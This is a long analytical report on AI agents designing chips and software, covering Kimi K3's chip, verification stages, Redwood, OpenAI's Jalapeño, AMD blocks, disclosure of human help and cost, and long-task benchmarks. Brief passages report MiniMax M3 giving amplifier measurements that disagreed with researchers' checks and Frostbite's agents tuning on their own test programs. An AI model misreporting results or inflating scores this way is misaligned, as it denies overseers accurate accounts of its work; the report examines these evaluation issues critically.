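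A model normally uses each active weight in one multiplication per token. With 554,000 weights and about 11,500 cycles per token, the chip would need to average about 48 multiplications per cycle. At perhaps 200 cells per multiply-accumulate unit, 48 units would take about 10,000 cells, less than 1% of the total. The other cells may handle other arithmetic, store data in registers or sit idle much of the time. The high cell count could also mean that some weights are outside the SRAM, either fixed in the gates or in a separate memory chip.

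The table below gives rough limits for each case. The third row assumes one ordinary memory channel that delivers 25 GB per second. The last row assumes unlimited memory bandwidth and a chip made entirely of multiply-accumulate units.

| Where the weights are | What limits the model | Most weights it could use per token |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip SRAM | 0.277 MB of storage | 0.55 million |
| Fixed in the gates | 1.46 million cells, at roughly one per weight | 1.5 million |
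| Separate memory chip | 25 GB per second | 5.7 million |
| Separate memory, unlimited bandwidth | About 7,300 multiply-accumulate units | 84 million |

If the chip processes several texts at once, it can reuse each weight after fetching it, which relaxes the third limit but not the fourth. K3's architecture splits a model into experts and uses only some of them for each token, so a nano model in separate memory could have more weights in total than the table shows. *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026) reports that K3 uses 104 billion weights per token. That is more than 1,200 times the highest limit in the table.

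The speed of 8,721 tokens per second therefore can't be compared with an ordinary chatbot's. The tokens may also be shorter. Even with only 64 numbers per token, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would take 6.4 million numbers, over ten times what the SRAM can hold. A model that fits in the SRAM needs a far smaller vocabulary, perhaps of single characters, in which case it has to produce several tokens to write a word.

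With 554,000 weights, the chip would perform about 4.8 billion multiplications per second. One core of a modern laptop can perform several times as many, and its cache can hold all the weights. The chip might use less energy, but the announcement doesn't include a power figure.

None of this contradicts Moonshot's claim that K3 took a design through the main steps in 48 hours, which is a substantial engineering job for a chip with 1.46 million cells. But if the weights are on the chip, the model is too small to be a useful assistant, and the design avoids one of the main difficulties in real AI chips, fetching billions of weights from off-chip memory fast enough. The independent study notes on Kimi K3 list a public repository, nano-kpu, which K3 wrote and which is apparently the chip's code. The model's configuration and the chip's memory map would show whether the weights are on the chip.

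*The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026) gives a better idea of what K3 can do with a real factory's process, though on much smaller circuits. It set K3 six tasks in analogue design, where circuits handle continuous voltages instead of ones and zeros, using a commercial 65-nanometre kit. One was to design an amplifier from a list of requirements, such as a gain of at least 60 decibels and a current of at most 200 microamperes. K3 passed five of the six when the researchers checked its results independently. It ran out of time on the other, which was to find and repair the faults in a voltage regulator from a description of its symptoms. MiniMax M3, another open model, passed only two and reported measurements for its amplifier that disagreed with the researchers'.

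### Different end points

The main runs ended at different stages:

| Run | Target | Duration | End point |
|---|---|---|---|
| VerCore | ASAP7, academic 7 nm kit | 12 hours | Layout at 1.48 GHz |
| VerTQ | FPGA | 80 hours | FPGA layout at 125 MHz, tested in simulation |
| Kimi K3's chip | Nangate 45 nm, academic library | 48 hours | Timing closed at 100 MHz, token speed from simulation |
| Architect Labs' Redwood | FPGA | Under two weeks | Design running on the FPGA |

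Only Redwood's circuits ran on physical hardware, so its longer duration is hard to compare with K3's 48 hours. Getting a design to work on an FPGA board can expose problems with clocks, memory and connections that don't appear in simulation, and solving them takes time.

OpenAI's November report on chip design includes two RISC-V experiments that test different abilities. In one, five models tried to improve the same open-source processor core. Even small gains were meaningful because they could be measured against the original design, and the shared starting point makes the models' results comparable. In the other, the model started from a specification and had to make the basic design choices itself. A core built this way is harder to judge without a good human design for the same requirements. Neither experiment resembles OpenAI's work on Jalapeño, which OpenAI (2026) says took nine months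 from design to production with its models' help.

Designs for a real manufacturing process can be much slower than the designs from these runs. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes a competition in which teams of people used language models to add circuits to a small RISC-V system. The organisers sent two of the winning designs for manufacture using Sky130, an open kit for a 130-nanometre process. One was an AES encryption circuit with 6,492 cells that runs at 57 MHz. Verkor's AES core runs at 3.2 GHz, but a factory cannot make it. Much of the difference in speed comes from the older process and from Verkor's instruction to ignore area and power.

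## Verifying a chip design, from simulation to silicon

A factory makes whatever is in the layout file, including any mistakes, so engineers check a design in several stages before paying to manufacture it. Each stage catches faults that the others can't. When a company says that an agent "verified" its chip, it may mean any of these stages.

### Simulation and coverage

A simulation checks the RTL's outputs only for the inputs someone tried. The multiply-accumulate unit from the earlier example has four-bit inputs and a 20-bit total. The largest possible product is 225, so a total that starts at zero can't overflow before the 4,661st cycle. A test of 1,000 cycles will pass whether or not the design handles overflow correctly. An engineer could try every state of a unit this small, but a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has $2^{64}$ pairs of inputs. Testing them all at a billion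 pairs per second would take almost 600 years.

Engineers measure coverage to find out what their tests have missed. Code coverage is the share of the RTL's lines that ran during simulation. A high score is easy to reach, since the unit's one main line runs on the first cycle. Functional coverage is harder to achieve. Engineers list the situations they want to test, such as an overflow or a reset in the middle of a sum, and the simulator records which ones occurred. A design with 100% functional coverage can still have bugs, because the list may omit something important and a situation counts as covered even if nothing checked the output.

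### Proving that two circuits match

A formal equivalence checker proves mathematically that two versions of a circuit behave the same for every input, without trying the inputs one by one. Engineers routinely use it to confirm that synthesis preserved the behaviour of the RTL. It also suits an agent that rewrites existing circuits, because the original circuit defines the correct behaviour.

The proof is fairly easy if the registers stay where they were. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, an article in the Chinese technology publication 雷峰网, gives the example of a circuit that adds 16 products. A chain of adders adds them one after another, while a tree adds neighbouring pairs first and finishes in four levels. Both give the same sum for whole numbers, so the checker only has to compare the logic between one set of registers and the next. With floating-point numbers, rounding can differ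 between the two orders, so the circuits may not match exactly.

Moving or removing registers makes the proof much harder. Suppose an agent shortens a multiplier from two clock cycles to one. Each answer is still right, but it now arrives a cycle early, which the surrounding circuits may not be designed to handle. The removed register may also have held a result whenever the next circuit paused. Without it, new data arriving during a pause overwrites that result. Tests that never pause the next circuit won't reveal this.

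Sequential equivalence checking covers such cases. The checker starts both versions from a valid reset state, works out which states correspond, and tries to prove that every legal sequence of inputs leads to acceptable behaviour. Sometimes there are too many states and the proof never finishes, which doesn't mean that the circuit is wrong. Even when the proof finishes, the new circuit will reproduce any bug in the old one, and the proof won't apply to inputs that an engineer wrongly ruled out as illegal.

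A new design has no earlier version to compare with, so engineers have to state the required behaviour and prove that the design follows it. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person directed a group of AI agents to build a whole stack, from application to chip, in five weeks. The paper specifies how strong the guarantees are at each layer, which varies. This matters because a proof about one layer doesn't protect against a fault in the layer below.

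### Timing and layout checks

The delays in a timing analysis vary with voltage and temperature, and some chips come out of the factory slower than others. Engineers therefore repeat the analysis for several combinations of these conditions, called corners. Suppose a path takes 600 picoseconds in typical conditions and 780 in the slowest corner. Both delays fit within the 1,000 picoseconds that a 1 GHz clock allows. A 1.5 GHz clock allows only 667, so the design would work in typical conditions but fail in the slowest corner.

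Signals can also arrive too early and overwrite a value before the next register has stored it. In a finished chip, this fault is worse than a path that is too slow, because lowering the clock rate can fix only the slow path.

The timing analysis and layout checks don't test whether the circuit does what its designers wanted, so a multiplier that adds its inputs instead of multiplying them could pass both.

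OpenAI's comparison of five models on two open-source RISC-V cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, stopped before this stage. According to 雷峰网, the score combined instructions per cycle on hidden programs with a clock rate estimated by Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. A core scored zero if it failed a functional check or was more than 16 times as large as the original. The models generally scored higher when they designed a core from a written specification than when they improved the existing one. But OpenAI acknowledges, 凤凰网 reports, that a new core could leave out features such as performance counters, so a higher score doesn't make it a better product.

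### Academic and factory design kits

Timing and layout checks are only as accurate as the process design kit they use. Researchers use academic kits such as ASAP7, which Verkor's agent used, because factories keep their own kits confidential. A layout that passes ASAP7's design rules has wires far enough apart for a hypothetical factory, but a real factory can't make it because its rules, transistors and cell library are different. The same is true of layouts made with the Nangate library, which Kimi K3 used.

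The RTL can carry over, but engineers would have to redo nearly everything after it. They would synthesise the design with the factory's cells, replace any placeholder memories with real ones and repeat the placement, routing and timing analysis in every corner. They would also need parts that an academic layout can omit, such as off-chip connections, protection against static electricity and circuits for finding defective chips. The clock rate may change a lot in the process.

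A company that wanted to manufacture Verkor's processor would therefore still need specialists in physical design, memory, packaging and testing. It would also need someone to specify exactly what the chip should do. Krishna and colleagues list the need for very precise specifications among the limitations of their first system.

### FPGA prototypes

An FPGA runs the design as a physical circuit, often thousands of times faster than a simulator, so engineers can test it with much longer runs of real programs.

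In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), agents developed a RISC-V processor whose final version completes about 731 iterations of the CoreMark benchmark per second at 130 MHz. During development, a change to the branch predictor, which guesses where a program will go next, looked fine in a short test. In a long run, however, the processor slowed down at iteration 238 and stayed slow. The final version reaches that iteration in a third of a second. A simulator that runs 10,000 clock cycles per second would take more than an hour to get there, and most quick tests would stop long before that.

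The FPGA can't show how the finished chip will perform, because it implements every circuit with general-purpose blocks that are larger, slower and less efficient than gates made for one purpose. Its clock rate, power and area are therefore poor guides to the chip's, and timing faults in the chip's layout won't appear on the FPGA.

### Tape-out and measured silicon

Tape-out shows that someone considered a design good enough to pay for, not that the design passed a test. That decision is stronger evidence when more money is at stake. The design in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* went to a community shuttle, where many small projects share the cost of one production run. A mistake there costs far less than one in a flagship GPU, so the owner can afford to take more risk.

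Engineers find out whether the chip works when they switch on the first samples, a stage called bring-up. They can then test its functions on real silicon and measure its speed and power, which they could only estimate before. But a few good samples don't show what share of the chips made will work, how long they will last or whether a rare combination of events will make them fail. Futurum Group's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* also lists system integration and mature software among the work that remains after tape-out.

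### Redwood: a prototype and a projection

Architect Labs says its AI accelerator, Redwood, achieved high coverage with no hardware bugs. It also claims better performance per watt than a Jetson, NVIDIA's small computer for robots and other devices. *Redwood* (2026) describes how two human architects wrote the specification and an AI system produced everything below it, including the performance model, the RTL, the formal proofs, the software and the verification environments. These environments use UVM, the chip industry's standard framework for generating test inputs, checking outputs and recording coverage.

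High coverage means less when the same system writes both the design and the tests. Suppose the specification requires rounding to the nearest whole number but doesn't define the result for 2.5. If the AI system assumes 2.5 becomes 3, it will probably build that assumption into the RTL, the tests and the proofs. They will all match, and coverage can reach 100%, even if the architects wanted 2. Verkor's first processor was better protected against such errors because its reference was Spike, a simulator that other people had written.

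Running the design on an FPGA provides some independent evidence that it works. Peddie (2026), in *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon*, calls the project "a prototype and a projection" but reports that a version called Redwood Nano runs transformer inference on AMD's Versal FPGA. A serious fault in the main calculations would probably spoil the results, so the central parts of the design evidently work together. Rare faults could remain, so "no hardware bugs" can only mean that nobody has found one yet.

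The comparison with the Jetson belongs to the projection. Architect Labs measured the design on the FPGA, then estimated how it would perform on an 8-nanometre process. This is a sensible choice of process, since NVIDIA's current Orin chips also use 8-nanometre technology. But performance per watt depends on a clock rate and a power figure that nobody can measure until the chip exists. If the real clock were 15% slower than projected and the power 20% higher, the result would be

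$$\frac{0.85}{1.20} \approx 0.71$$

of the projected value, and a projected lead of 40% would disappear.

Memory is another difficulty. If the FPGA runs at 200 MHz and the chip at 1 GHz, the same memory delivers only a fifth as many bytes per clock cycle to the chip. A design that rarely waits for memory on the FPGA might wait most of the time on the chip. Generating text is usually limited by memory bandwidth, so multiplying the FPGA's speed by the ratio of the clock rates could greatly overstate the chip's speed.

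The Jetson is also improving. R&D World reports that a software update raised the peak performance of the Orin Nano from 40 to 67 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA plans to release a successor in the first half of 2027 that uses 40% less power for the same performance, which would make it about 1.67 times as efficient. To stay ahead, Redwood would need to beat the current model's efficiency by more than that factor, and it would first have to go through layout, tape-out and manufacture.

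### Jalapeño

Engineers have tested manufactured chips of OpenAI's Jalapeño design, a stage Redwood has not yet reached. Jalapeño is also a different kind of evidence, because the models worked on parts of a chip that a team of engineers was designing.

According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), OpenAI did the core design and the chip company Broadcom contributed specific expertise. The models' best-documented work was on arithmetic circuits. They reworked adders, multipliers and number conversion in the vector unit, and redesigned floating-point and low-precision dot-product circuits in the matrix unit. They tried different logic, moved work between pipeline stages, let operations share hardware and reduced the data stored between stages.

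| Part of Jalapeño | Change in standard-cell area | Change in delay |
|---|---|---|
| One multiplier | About 15% smaller | Two clock cycles to one |
| One adder | About 15% smaller | Still two cycles |
| Vector unit | About 13% smaller | Not given |
| Matrix unit | About 10% smaller | Not given |

This work began in early 2025 with either o3-mini, according to 雷峰网, or GPT-4o, according to 凤凰网. Both are much less capable than the models of late 2026, so useful work on arithmetic circuits didn't require today's abilities.

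Bring-up confirmed the improvements, according to 凤凰网. It can show that the rewritten circuits work in the finished chip, but it can't directly measure how much area they saved, because nobody manufactured a Jalapeño with the old circuits. The 13% and 10% are OpenAI's estimates, and they cover only the standard cells in those two units. If the matrix unit's cells had taken up 30% of the chip and the vector unit's 10%, the saving would have been about 4% of the whole chip. The engineers could use the freed space for more computing power, and OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) says the circuit changes helped them do so on schedule.

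The same post reports that, on three open models, the complete chip handled 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt at peak throughput as NVIDIA's systems. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), outside analysts writing for SemiAnalysis, describe in *OpenAI Jalapeño* how they visited OpenAI's labs and ran their own benchmark on the chip with OpenAI's engineers. This is much better evidence than a simulation, though it isn't a test on hardware that an outsider bought and set up alone.

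The efficiency figure is measured throughput divided by each maker's published power rating. For the model GPT-OSS 120B, OpenAI reports 85,448 tokens per second per kilowatt for Jalapeño, rated at 700 watts, and 44,960 for NVIDIA's GB200, rated at 1,200 watts. That works out to about 59,800 and 54,000 tokens per second per chip, so Jalapeño is only about 11% faster, and most of its 1.9-fold efficiency advantage comes from its lower power rating. OpenAI measured Jalapeño's sustained power at no more than 550 watts in these tests, so its real efficiency may be higher, but NVIDIA's chip may also use less than its rating.

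None of these results shows how much the models contributed. The comparison is between two complete chips, and Jalapeño's memory, network and overall architecture also affect its speed.

### How the work was divided

*‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) reports that OpenAI went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, half the typical time, which the company credits partly to its models. Shan and colleagues count about 16 months because they start in mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. The two figures are consistent if the detailed design began in early 2025, which is also when OpenAI began using the models on the project. The shorter figure leaves out the earlier months, when people were presumably deciding what kind of chip to build.

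Even the nine months can't be attributed to AI alone. SemiAnalysis takes the project as proof that AI is speeding up chip design, but also credits heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team.

Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware programme, has explained why engineers stayed closely involved. At an event held by Synopsys, which makes chip-design software, he said that agents for hardware are "a lot less straightforward" than the cycle of writing, compiling and testing code, Futurum Group reports. Shrinking a circuit may make it miss its clock target or disrupt neighbouring circuits, and someone has to decide whether the change is still worthwhile.

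Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, describes a similar role for the models in remarks quoted in Briefly's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI's tech found chip optimizations*. He said engineers took components that people had already optimised and had a model use computing power to improve them further. He said the models found changes that would have taken human designers weeks.

### AMD's chips

OpenAI's work with AMD started from stronger designs. AMD's engineers had spent years optimising the circuits of its flagship GPU, but OpenAI's models still improved some blocks by up to 14% in power, performance and area (PPA). OpenAI estimates that the collaboration achieved about a year's normal progress in less than five months. AMD also verified gains of less than 10% in important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

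The models edited the RTL directly. After each change, Synopsys' tools checked whether the block still behaved as before and estimated its power, performance and area. Equivalence checking is most useful when a trusted version already exists, as it did for each of AMD's blocks. 雷峰网 points out that OpenAI hasn't said which kind of equivalence check it used or how many versions the tools rejected. The kind of check matters if a model moved registers, because a comparison that assumes fixed registers wouldn't be enough.

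The 14% is also hard to interpret. It is the best result, not the average, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of it comes from lower power, higher speed or smaller area. It applies to individual blocks. If a block takes up 5% of a GPU, making it 14% smaller shrinks the GPU by only 0.7%.

AMD has sent some of the changes for manufacture, which shows that it was confident enough to risk an expensive production run on them. Others are in the production files for later versions. There are no published measurements from the manufactured chips, so the gains are still estimates from design tools. Jalapeño's circuits have passed a test that AMD's haven't, though AMD's older, more heavily optimised designs were harder to improve.

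### Useful work and independent work

Jalapeño and the AMD project are the best evidence so far that models are useful in chip design. The engineers needed the chips for their own purposes, and a bad circuit could have delayed them by months and cost a lot of money, so they had good reason to reject changes that looked good only in a demonstration. Verkor, by contrast, could publish its processor without anyone depending on it.

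The same arrangement makes it harder to tell what the models could do alone, since engineers could choose the blocks and discard poor suggestions. A model that produced one excellent circuit and 99 useless ones could still be valuable to a team with good checks, but it would be a poor choice for an unattended run. OpenAI hasn't published the number of failed proposals or the hours engineers spent on them. Verkor's 12-hour run is better evidence of what models can do independently.

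OpenAI and Synopsys are training a model called GPT-Synopsys to operate professional chip-design tools. It is meant to read timing errors, verification results and area reports, then propose the next version of the circuit, which is work that engineers do now. 雷峰网 expects the model's value to depend on whether it can recognise hopeless designs before running expensive verification and layout on them.

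## Counting human help, cost and failed attempts

OpenAI leaves out its failed proposals and its engineers' hours, and such omissions are common. Developers often call a run "autonomous" without saying what people did, what the run cost or how many other attempts failed. Readers need these facts to judge how much the model can do alone, though they can judge the finished artefact without them.

### Help before, during and after a run

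Before a run, people write the specification, collect tests and choose the tools. During it, they may add tests, restart the agent or change its instructions. Afterwards, they choose which result to publish, repair it if necessary and decide how to present it.

Every run needs some help beforehand, such as a detailed specification, which makes the task easier but can still leave all the later work to the agent. Help during the run is harder to weigh because it can pass on what a person learned by watching the agent fail. For example, a test written because the agent is stuck may show it where the fault is, as well as what the product must do, which a test written in advance would also show. Finding the fault often takes most of the effort, so such a test may spare the agent much of the task.

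For the C compiler, Carlini began by writing the prompt, setting a few design requirements, finding good test suites and writing build scripts for open-source software. He later added more tests, continuous integration and a comparison with GCC, each in response to a problem the agents had run into. He also gave some agents standing roles, such as merging duplicate code.

A critic quoted by InfoQ counts this as constant work by a human engineer. But according to the one human-written paragraph in Anthropic's README, a person wrote tests but never debugged interactively with Claude or gave it feedback on code quality. These descriptions are compatible, since 16 agents wrote all the code in two weeks, while one person wrote the prompt and tests and changed the test system several times in response to the agents' failures. Carlini disclosed the small amount of help after the run, saying that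 the demonstration video relied on GCC's assembler and linker.

Redwood is harder to classify. Architect Labs's August press release describes the two architects who wrote the specification as "working on the project", which could mean that they also reviewed results and revised the specification during the run of just under two weeks. The company says it can regenerate and recheck the hardware within 48 hours of most changes to the specification, which would allow about seven rounds of revision. If the architects made even a few such revisions, they were helping during the run. If the two weeks began when the specification was finished, that figure also excludes the time spent writing it.

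For Architect Labs' later processor, Frostbite, people chose the 25 test programs that defined what the chip should be good at, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). The team also deleted the agents' first specification, which was 141 pages long.

A run can also be autonomous even if people guide the project between runs. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin, the engineer behind Cursor's browser, says that nobody can steer a run once it starts, only stop it. But Lin could change the instructions between runs, for example to forbid outside libraries. Each new run began with lessons from the last, so an account of the final run alone would miss much of the human contribution.

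Published prompts can be incomplete. Krishna and colleagues print the instructions for all four of their later designs and mark two requests that came "later on". They write that they changed VerTQ's timing target after the agent had built an initial version, but its printed instructions include only one target, 125 MHz.

*LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* gives a clearer account of who did what, though it claims less autonomy than most of the other projects. A person set the goals at each stage, proposed directions such as out-of-order execution, approved work and decided when to stop. The agents did the detailed design, coding and verification. The paper also counts the worker agents' evaluations: 115 simulations, 40 FPGA builds and 4 runs on the board.

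### What developers disclose about the main runs

| Run | Model | Duration | Agents | Tokens or cost | Known human input | Published code or logs | Attempts disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's C compiler | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 weeks | 16 | 2.14 billion tokens, just under $20,000 | Prompt and tests, then new tests and checks during the run | Code and its history | Earlier models' attempts, no count |
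| Cursor's browser | GPT-5.2 | About a week | About 2,000 at peak | "Trillions" of tokens | Instructions, changed between runs | Code and its history | Several runs, no count |
| Cursor and NVIDIA's kernels | Undisclosed | 3 weeks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | One file of instructions, a benchmark | Final kernels | One run per language |
| VerCore | Undisclosed | 12 hours | Undisclosed | No measured total | 219-word specification, decision to stop | Code promised | Several versions, no count of runs |
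| VerTQ | Unnamed models from April 2026 | 80 hours | Undisclosed | 12 times VerCore's cost | Instructions, papers, existing software, a new timing target | Prompts | One of four designs chosen from a larger number |
| Kimi K3's chip | Kimi K3 | 48 hours | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Code | Undisclosed |
| MiniTriton | Kimi K3 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Code | Undisclosed |
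| Redwood | Undisclosed | Under 2 weeks | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Specification by two architects | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

The compiler has the fullest record, which is partly why it has attracted so much detailed criticism. Nobody can criticise Redwood's code in as much detail without access to it.

Cursor's browser shows why published code matters. Lin announced it on 14 January 2026 with a short video and a link to the code. Two days later, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Cursor then added build instructions, which Willison followed. In a later demonstration, the browser displayed Wikipedia and CNN slowly but usably. Some of the builds may have failed because Cursor tolerated small errors during a run. The browser worked to some extent, but the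 announcement gave readers no version they could build to confirm it. If a person repaired the build, that would count as human help after the run.

### What the compiler cost

The project cost just under $20,000 and produced 100,000 lines, which is about 20 cents per line. The nearly 2,000 sessions cost about $10 each, and in each one an agent read a million tokens and wrote 70,000 on average. The agents read about 14 tokens for every one they wrote because they had to learn their way around the project in each new session.

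Cost per line is a poor measure because unnecessary code lowers it. If the agent assigned to remove duplicate code had cut 20,000 lines without breaking anything, the compiler would have been better, but its cost per line would have risen from 20 to 25 cents.

*One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes, annoyed by the publicity for Cursor's browser, built one with a single agent in three days. It has 20,000 lines of Rust, compared with about 1.6 million for Cursor's, and uses no outside Rust libraries. The 80-to-1 ratio doesn't measure efficiency, because the two browsers have different features. But a developer quoted in *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale* says that two established projects, Ladybird and Servo, do much more than Cursor's browser with about a million lines each.

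The dollar figure also depends on the price per token. Kimi charges $3 per million input tokens for K3, $0.30 per million for input still stored from an earlier request, and $15 per million output tokens. At those prices, the tokens used to build the compiler would cost $8,100 with no stored input and $3,240 with 90% of the input stored, which Kimi says is typical for coding. K3 might need more tokens than Claude for the same job, or might fail at it, so K3 could not necessarily have built the compiler for $3,240.

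The $20,000 excludes the billions spent on training the model, Carlini's labour, and the decades of work behind the test suites and reference compilers, according to *Sixteen Claude AI agents working together created a new C compiler*. Carlini's labour matters more than the other two when comparing the agents with people. It's reasonable to leave those out, because all the model's users share the training costs and a human team would also get GCC and its tests for free.

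The comparison should include Carlini's labour, but he doesn't say how many hours he spent. At $150 an hour, 40 hours would add $6,000, and four 40-hour weeks would add $24,000, which is more than the tokens cost. The earlier attempts with weaker models also cost money, and he probably used some of what he learned from them in the final harness.

Compiler tests run on ordinary computers, so hardware is a smaller expense for compilers than for GPU kernels. If Lin and colleagues used all 27 GPUs for the whole three weeks, they used 13,608 GPU-hours. At an assumed rental price of $5 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $68,000, not including payment for the model. Licences for commercial chip design software can be another large expense. Architect Labs used such software for Redwood, while VerCore and K3's chip relied on open-source tools.

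### Tens of billions of tokens

In their paper, Krishna and colleagues don't give a token count for the 12-hour run that produced VerCore. They say only that their system has to be able to handle projects that take "many tens of billions of tokens". Tom's Hardware's *AI agent designs a complete RISC-V CPU from a 219-word spec sheet* instead reports that VerCore itself required that many, which would be many times the compiler's total for a much smaller product.

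To use 30 billion tokens in 12 hours, Verkor would have had to average 2.5 billion an hour, about 400 times the compiler project's rate. Willison reproduces a screen from a later Cursor run that shows 13.4 billion tokens used after 46 hours with about 120 agents. At the same pace per agent, Verkor would have needed about a thousand agents. That is possible, but it would be surprising for a small processor.

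The work can probably be done with far fewer tokens. Hsu's *From Natural Language to a 1.55 GHz Verified GDS on ASAP7* describes taking a similar five-stage processor to a finished layout on a single workstation with a consumer subscription to a model, which is unlikely to cover anything close to 30 billion tokens. The designs aren't identical, as Hsu's processor seems to lack VerCore's multiplication instructions.

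Cursor's claim that its browser took "trillions" of tokens is easier to believe. At the pace of the later run, 2,000 agents would use about 800 billion tokens in a week. That would cost roughly $900,000 at K3's prices if 90% of the input were cached. Cursor hasn't published the actual bill, and the agents may not have kept up that pace all week. Goldman (2026) notes in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* that such runs are still expensive even though prices have fallen steeply.

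### The effect of choosing the best run

Suppose a model succeeds at a task one time in ten. If a company makes $n$ independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^n = 1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

for $p = 0.1$ and $n = 10$. The company would therefore have something to publish 65% of the time, and with 22 attempts the chance rises to 90%. Each published run could be completely genuine, with no human help at all, and readers would still overestimate the model if they heard only about the success.

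More attempts also make a success less useful for telling a good model from a poor one. If one model succeeds half the time and another 5% of the time, the better model is ten times as likely to succeed when each gets one attempt. When each gets 20, the better model is only about 1.6 times as likely to succeed at least once, because it almost certainly will and the poorer one has a 64% chance. These figures assume independent attempts, but in practice engineers usually fix the harness after each failure, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

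Failed attempts also raise the average cost of a success. If each attempt costs $20,000 and one in ten succeeds, a success costs $200,000 on average, which is the figure a company needs if it wants to repeat the result.

None of this applies to ideas that an agent tries and rejects within a single run. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Designed a CPU From Scratch* that Architect Labs' system considered 58 design ideas for Frostbite and kept 37. Discarding the others is part of the design work, and the run's total cost already includes them. The problem arises when people discard whole runs or tasks and don't report them. Krishna and colleagues, for example, don't say how their newer system did on the design tasks they left out of the paper.

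Tuning a design on the programs used to test it can also inflate its score. Frostbite's agents could tune their design on 10 of the 25 test programs. Four of its processing tiles were 6.02 times as efficient as a conventional core on those programs, but only 3.83 times as efficient on the 15 that the agents hadn't seen. Architect Labs' headline figure of 4.59 combines both groups. The 3.83 figure is the better guide to how the chip would perform on similar software, though all these figures come from simulation.

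### "Months of expert work"

Developers often describe the value of a run by how long the work would take people. Lin and colleagues say that kernel gains like theirs usually take experts months or years, and Lin compares the browser with projects that take human teams months. Kimi says that K3 reproduced a set of astrophysics results in about two hours and that the same job would take an experienced researcher one to two weeks. These are estimates, and none of these developers reported timing people on the same task.

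*Pushing the Limits of Machine Design* estimates that the work on a human-designed processor with the same behaviour took about 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years, while the automatic method took less than five hours. This compares human labour with computer time. A fair comparison would also count the hours people spent preparing the examples and setting up the run.

Sixteen agents working day and night for two weeks put in up to 5,376 agent-hours, as many hours as one person works in 134 forty-hour weeks. The shorter calendar time is an advantage when a company needs the product soon. But it comes partly from running many agents without breaks, so it doesn't show that one agent works faster than one engineer.

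The human estimate must also be for a product of the same quality. Some people compared the compiler's two weeks with GCC's 37 years. InfoQ quotes Steve Sinofsky's objection that GCC already worked for the C language of 1987, and that the later years went into new language features, processors and optimisations. Verkor's comparison has a similar problem, because the 18 to 36 months in its paper are for a leading-edge chip, while VerCore is a small core that nobody has manufactured. Tom's Hardware reports the researchers' estimate that bringing such a design to production would still take five to ten human experts.

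Carlini says the compiler cost a fraction of what it would have cost him to write it himself. He didn't measure the difference, but it seems large enough to make the claim convincing. At $100 an hour, the $20,000 spent on the compiler would pay for 200 hours of work, or five working weeks. It's hard to believe that one person could write a C compiler that builds Linux for three kinds of processor in that time, even if the compiler produced slow code. Adding the cost of a few weeks of Carlini's own labour to the $20,000 probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

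The kernel claim is less certain, because "months or years" is a wide range and the 235 problems vary greatly in difficulty. Lin and colleagues could test it by giving several kernel engineers a random sample of the problems, with the same baseline code, GPUs and tests, and recording how long each engineer takes to match the speed of the agents' kernels. Twenty problems would be enough for a rough estimate and would also show how often the engineers beat the agents.

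## What repeated tests show that single runs cannot

Benchmarks for long tasks run each model several times on every task, so they measure how often the model succeeds, unlike a demonstration of one successful run.

Several attempts at each task can also separate models that look equal after one. Suppose two models each solve half of a benchmark's tasks on average. Model A always solves the same half and never the other, while model B has an even chance on every task:

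| | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in three | Solved all three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% |

The last two columns are known as pass@3 and pass^3. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes adding both to a coding benchmark. Model B suits a kernel engineer who can time three versions and keep the best. Model A is better for someone who has to use whatever comes back, if they know which tasks it can do. A published demonstration is closest to pass@n, and n is usually undisclosed.

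Cost is the main obstacle to repeating long runs. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of a single attempt at up to hundreds of dollars and a full set at tens of thousands.

### Three benchmarks for long tasks

**SWE-Marathon** has 20 tasks that would each take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. Agents get between 2 and 10 hours and aren't told the limit. One task, which resembles Carlini's project, is to write a C compiler in Rust, using GCC only to assemble and link. The agent can practise on three suites with more than 780 tests. The verifier then adds a fourth suite that the agent hasn't seen, checks that about 900 programs behave the same as when GCC compiles them, and checks that the compiler isn't just a wrapper around GCC. Every program has to match, so a compiler with a 99% pass rate, like Carlini's on most suites, would get about nine programs wrong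 and fail.

In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts per task, for 1,300 runs in total. No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. In a talk with the same title, Desai puts the best rate at 26%.

Running this many attempts also shows how agents tend to fail. In a sample of 526 failed runs, 42% ended with code that didn't work and 31% ran out of time. In nearly all of them, the agent tested its work poorly, so better checks might have exposed the fault before it submitted. Persistence alone didn't help. One agent made the same tool call 877 times in a row. Across tasks, the fifth of attempts that used the most tokens on each task succeeded 8.3% of the time, compared with 11.3% for the fifth that used the fewest.

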